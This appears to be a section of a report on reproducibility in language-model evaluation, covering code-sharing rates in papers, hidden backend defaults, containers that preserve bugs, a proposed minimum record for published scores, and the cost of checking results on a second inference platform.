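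The language model next looked for a link to the paper's code and for the name of the backend. When a link led to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a separate program searched the repository for files that specify a software environment, such as a list of required packages.

| What the paper provided | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository with an environment file | 3,860 | 42.8% |
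| GitHub repository with code but no environment file | 1,778 | 19.7% |
| GitHub link, but deleted, empty or without code | 460 | 5.1% |
| Link to another site, not inspected | 663 | 7.4% |
| No link | 2,257 | 25.0% |

Three quarters of the papers linked to code or a project page. Of the GitHub repositories, 63% had an environment file, or 68% excluding the 460 repositories without code. Of the 2,257 papers with no link, 820 (36%) named the backend, most often transformers or vLLM. So did 180 of the 460 papers whose repositories had no code. That leaves 1,717 papers, or 19% of the total, with neither usable code nor a named backend.

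Even the 3,860 may not identify the platform. The program accepted any file whose name was on a long list, without checking whether the file fixed the version of each package. Such files also don't normally record which GPU the authors used or how they launched the backend. The survey didn't measure how often papers report their hardware or number format.

To check the language model, the researchers classified 50 papers by hand at each of three stages:

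- For relevance, they agreed with the model on 44 of the 50. Most disagreements involved papers that used little-known open models, which it had missed.
- For links to code, they agreed on 48. The errors included a promise to release code later that the model had counted as a release.
- For the backend, they agreed on 47. The model had mostly mistaken low-level kernel libraries for complete backends.

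Because the samples are small, the true agreement on relevance could be from about 76% to 94%. The relevance errors suggest that 9,018 is too low, and the backend errors suggest that 36% is slightly too high. Neither correction would change the conclusion that many papers leave the backend unknown.

Reporting is also poor outside conference papers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results from leaderboards, developers and outside evaluators. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. These basic settings don't include hardware. Some of the missing settings may have been reported in documents that nobody had entered into the database, so the true figure could be lower.

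Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one organisation, which leaves readers no second result to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts and settings could explain much of the disagreement, but the missing records make this hard to check.

### How a container can preserve an error

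A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs with the same software on another computer. A pinned environment does a similar job by listing the exact version of every package. Both help other people repeat a result, but they also preserve any fault in the software.

In the comparison of backends, for example, the researchers ran every backend in one container with fixed versions, so anyone who runs that container on an H100 should get Ollama's 61.87% on GSM8K again, with the same hidden defaults. A single container can also limit which platforms get tested. The researchers left out TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own backend, because its packages conflicted with those of other backends.

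The faulty container that Coakley and colleagues found shows why papers need to record the versions of the libraries that the main library depends on. They used two containers, both with TensorFlow 2.9.1, Python 3.8.10 and Ubuntu 20.04.4. TensorFlow's developers built one with cuDNN 8.1.0, which had the bug, and NVIDIA built the other with cuDNN 8.4.1. Readers of a paper that reported only "TensorFlow 2.9.1" would not have known which container they needed. Repeat runs exposed this bug, but a bug that always gave the same wrong answer would have gone unnoticed in every copy of the container.

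A container also doesn't include the processor or the GPU driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU. The same container can therefore run different kernels on different machines.

Raff and Farris make a broader argument against relying on shared code. Word2vec, an influential method for turning words into vectors, came with a program, which other researchers used or translated instead of writing their own from the paper. Six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program doesn't follow the steps described in the paper. Raff and Farris suggest that without the code, failed attempts to reproduce the method would have exposed the mismatch sooner. They admit that they lack strong evidence for this, and one case can't establish how often shared code hides such mismatches.

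They also cite older work by Hatton, who gave independently written scientific programs the same inputs and found that the results agreed to only one significant figure. Rerunning any one of those programs from a container would not have revealed the disagreement. Withholding code seems a poor remedy, because other researchers need it to trace any difference they find. A better approach is to publish the container and also run the evaluation with a newer or different backend.

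### A minimum record for a published score

*The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends reporting the backend and its version, the exact model files, number format, hardware, decoding settings, prompt handling and any optimisations. The table adds the information a second evaluator would need to check for bias, using Ollama's GSM8K score as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a hash of the weights |
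| Processor | One NVIDIA H100 |
| Number formats | FP16 weights, with running sums in FP32 |
| Software | Ollama 0.13.5, the driver and library versions, and a copy of the container |
| Prompt | A hash of the token numbers that reached the model, including the extra start token |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.1, at most 32,768 new tokens |
| Batch size | 1 |
| Repeat runs | 12 runs, all 61.87% |
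| Second platform | transformers 4.57.0 on the same GPU: 78.47% |
| Answers | The text and mark for each of the 1,319 questions |

The prompt and decoding entries are useful only if the evaluator records what the backend actually did. A list of the settings the researchers requested from Ollama would have shown neither the extra token nor the penalty. With the answers and marks, other people can apply a paired test without rerunning the benchmark on the first platform.

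A version number alone may not be enough to recover the software later. In a January 2026 count of 200 inference engines, 44 had gone six months without an update to their main code. Keeping a copy of the software protects against losing access to it if it disappears.

An evaluator who uses a hosting company can't fill in every line, so the researchers recommend reporting the company's name, the model identifier, the date, all request settings and any version code the company supplies for its software. If a routing service chose the host, the record should include the host for each request. They also advise repeating important evaluations, because a company can change its platform without notice.

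Evaluators should also choose the backend before they see any scores. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B scored 35.86% with transformers and 38.89% with llama.cpp, so an author who tried several backends and reported the best score could gain about three points. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately.

### What a second platform costs

The price of a second run depends mostly on which backend it uses. *The Silent Hyperparameter* gives the speed of each backend on an H100 when it answers one question at a time. At those speeds, 198 GPQA answers averaging a hypothetical 10,000 tokens would take:

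| Backend | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 Thinking 30B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 7.6 hours | 42.9 hours |
| vLLM | 5.2 hours | 4.0 hours |
| SGLang | 5.0 hours | 3.6 hours |

These speeds are for GSM8K, and longer answers would probably run more slowly. Processing many questions together would greatly reduce the times. For the larger model, adding an SGLang run to a vLLM run would roughly double the total running time, while adding a transformers run instead would make it almost 12 times as long. The faster pair, vLLM and SGLang, is less independent if the two share kernels.

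Running only a random subset on the second platform saves most of this cost. If a tenth of the questions are marked differently on the two platforms, the paired test needs about 310 questions (2.6% of MMLU-Pro or 24% of GSM8K) to detect a 5-point shift with 80% probability. A 1-point shift would take about 7,800 questions, so a small subset can reveal a serious fault but can't show whether a narrow lead is real. GPQA Diamond has too few questions for even the 5-point test. The subset shouldn't favour questions with short answers, because some faults appear only in long answers.

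Another way to save money is to use the second platform only when two models' scores are close, since rounding could then change the ranking. But this would miss faults that widen a lead, such as Ollama's defaults, which widened Qwen3 4B's lead over Llama 3.1 8B.

Combining the two methods covers both cases. Suppose an evaluator has 20 results on benchmarks the size of GSM8K, reruns a random quarter of the questions for every result on a second platform, and then runs the remaining questions for the three closest results. This adds 36% to the computing time if both platforms run at the same speed, compared with 100% for repeating everything. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A random quarter is far better than no second platform for finding large faults, provided the evaluator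 decides what counts as "close" before seeing the scores.
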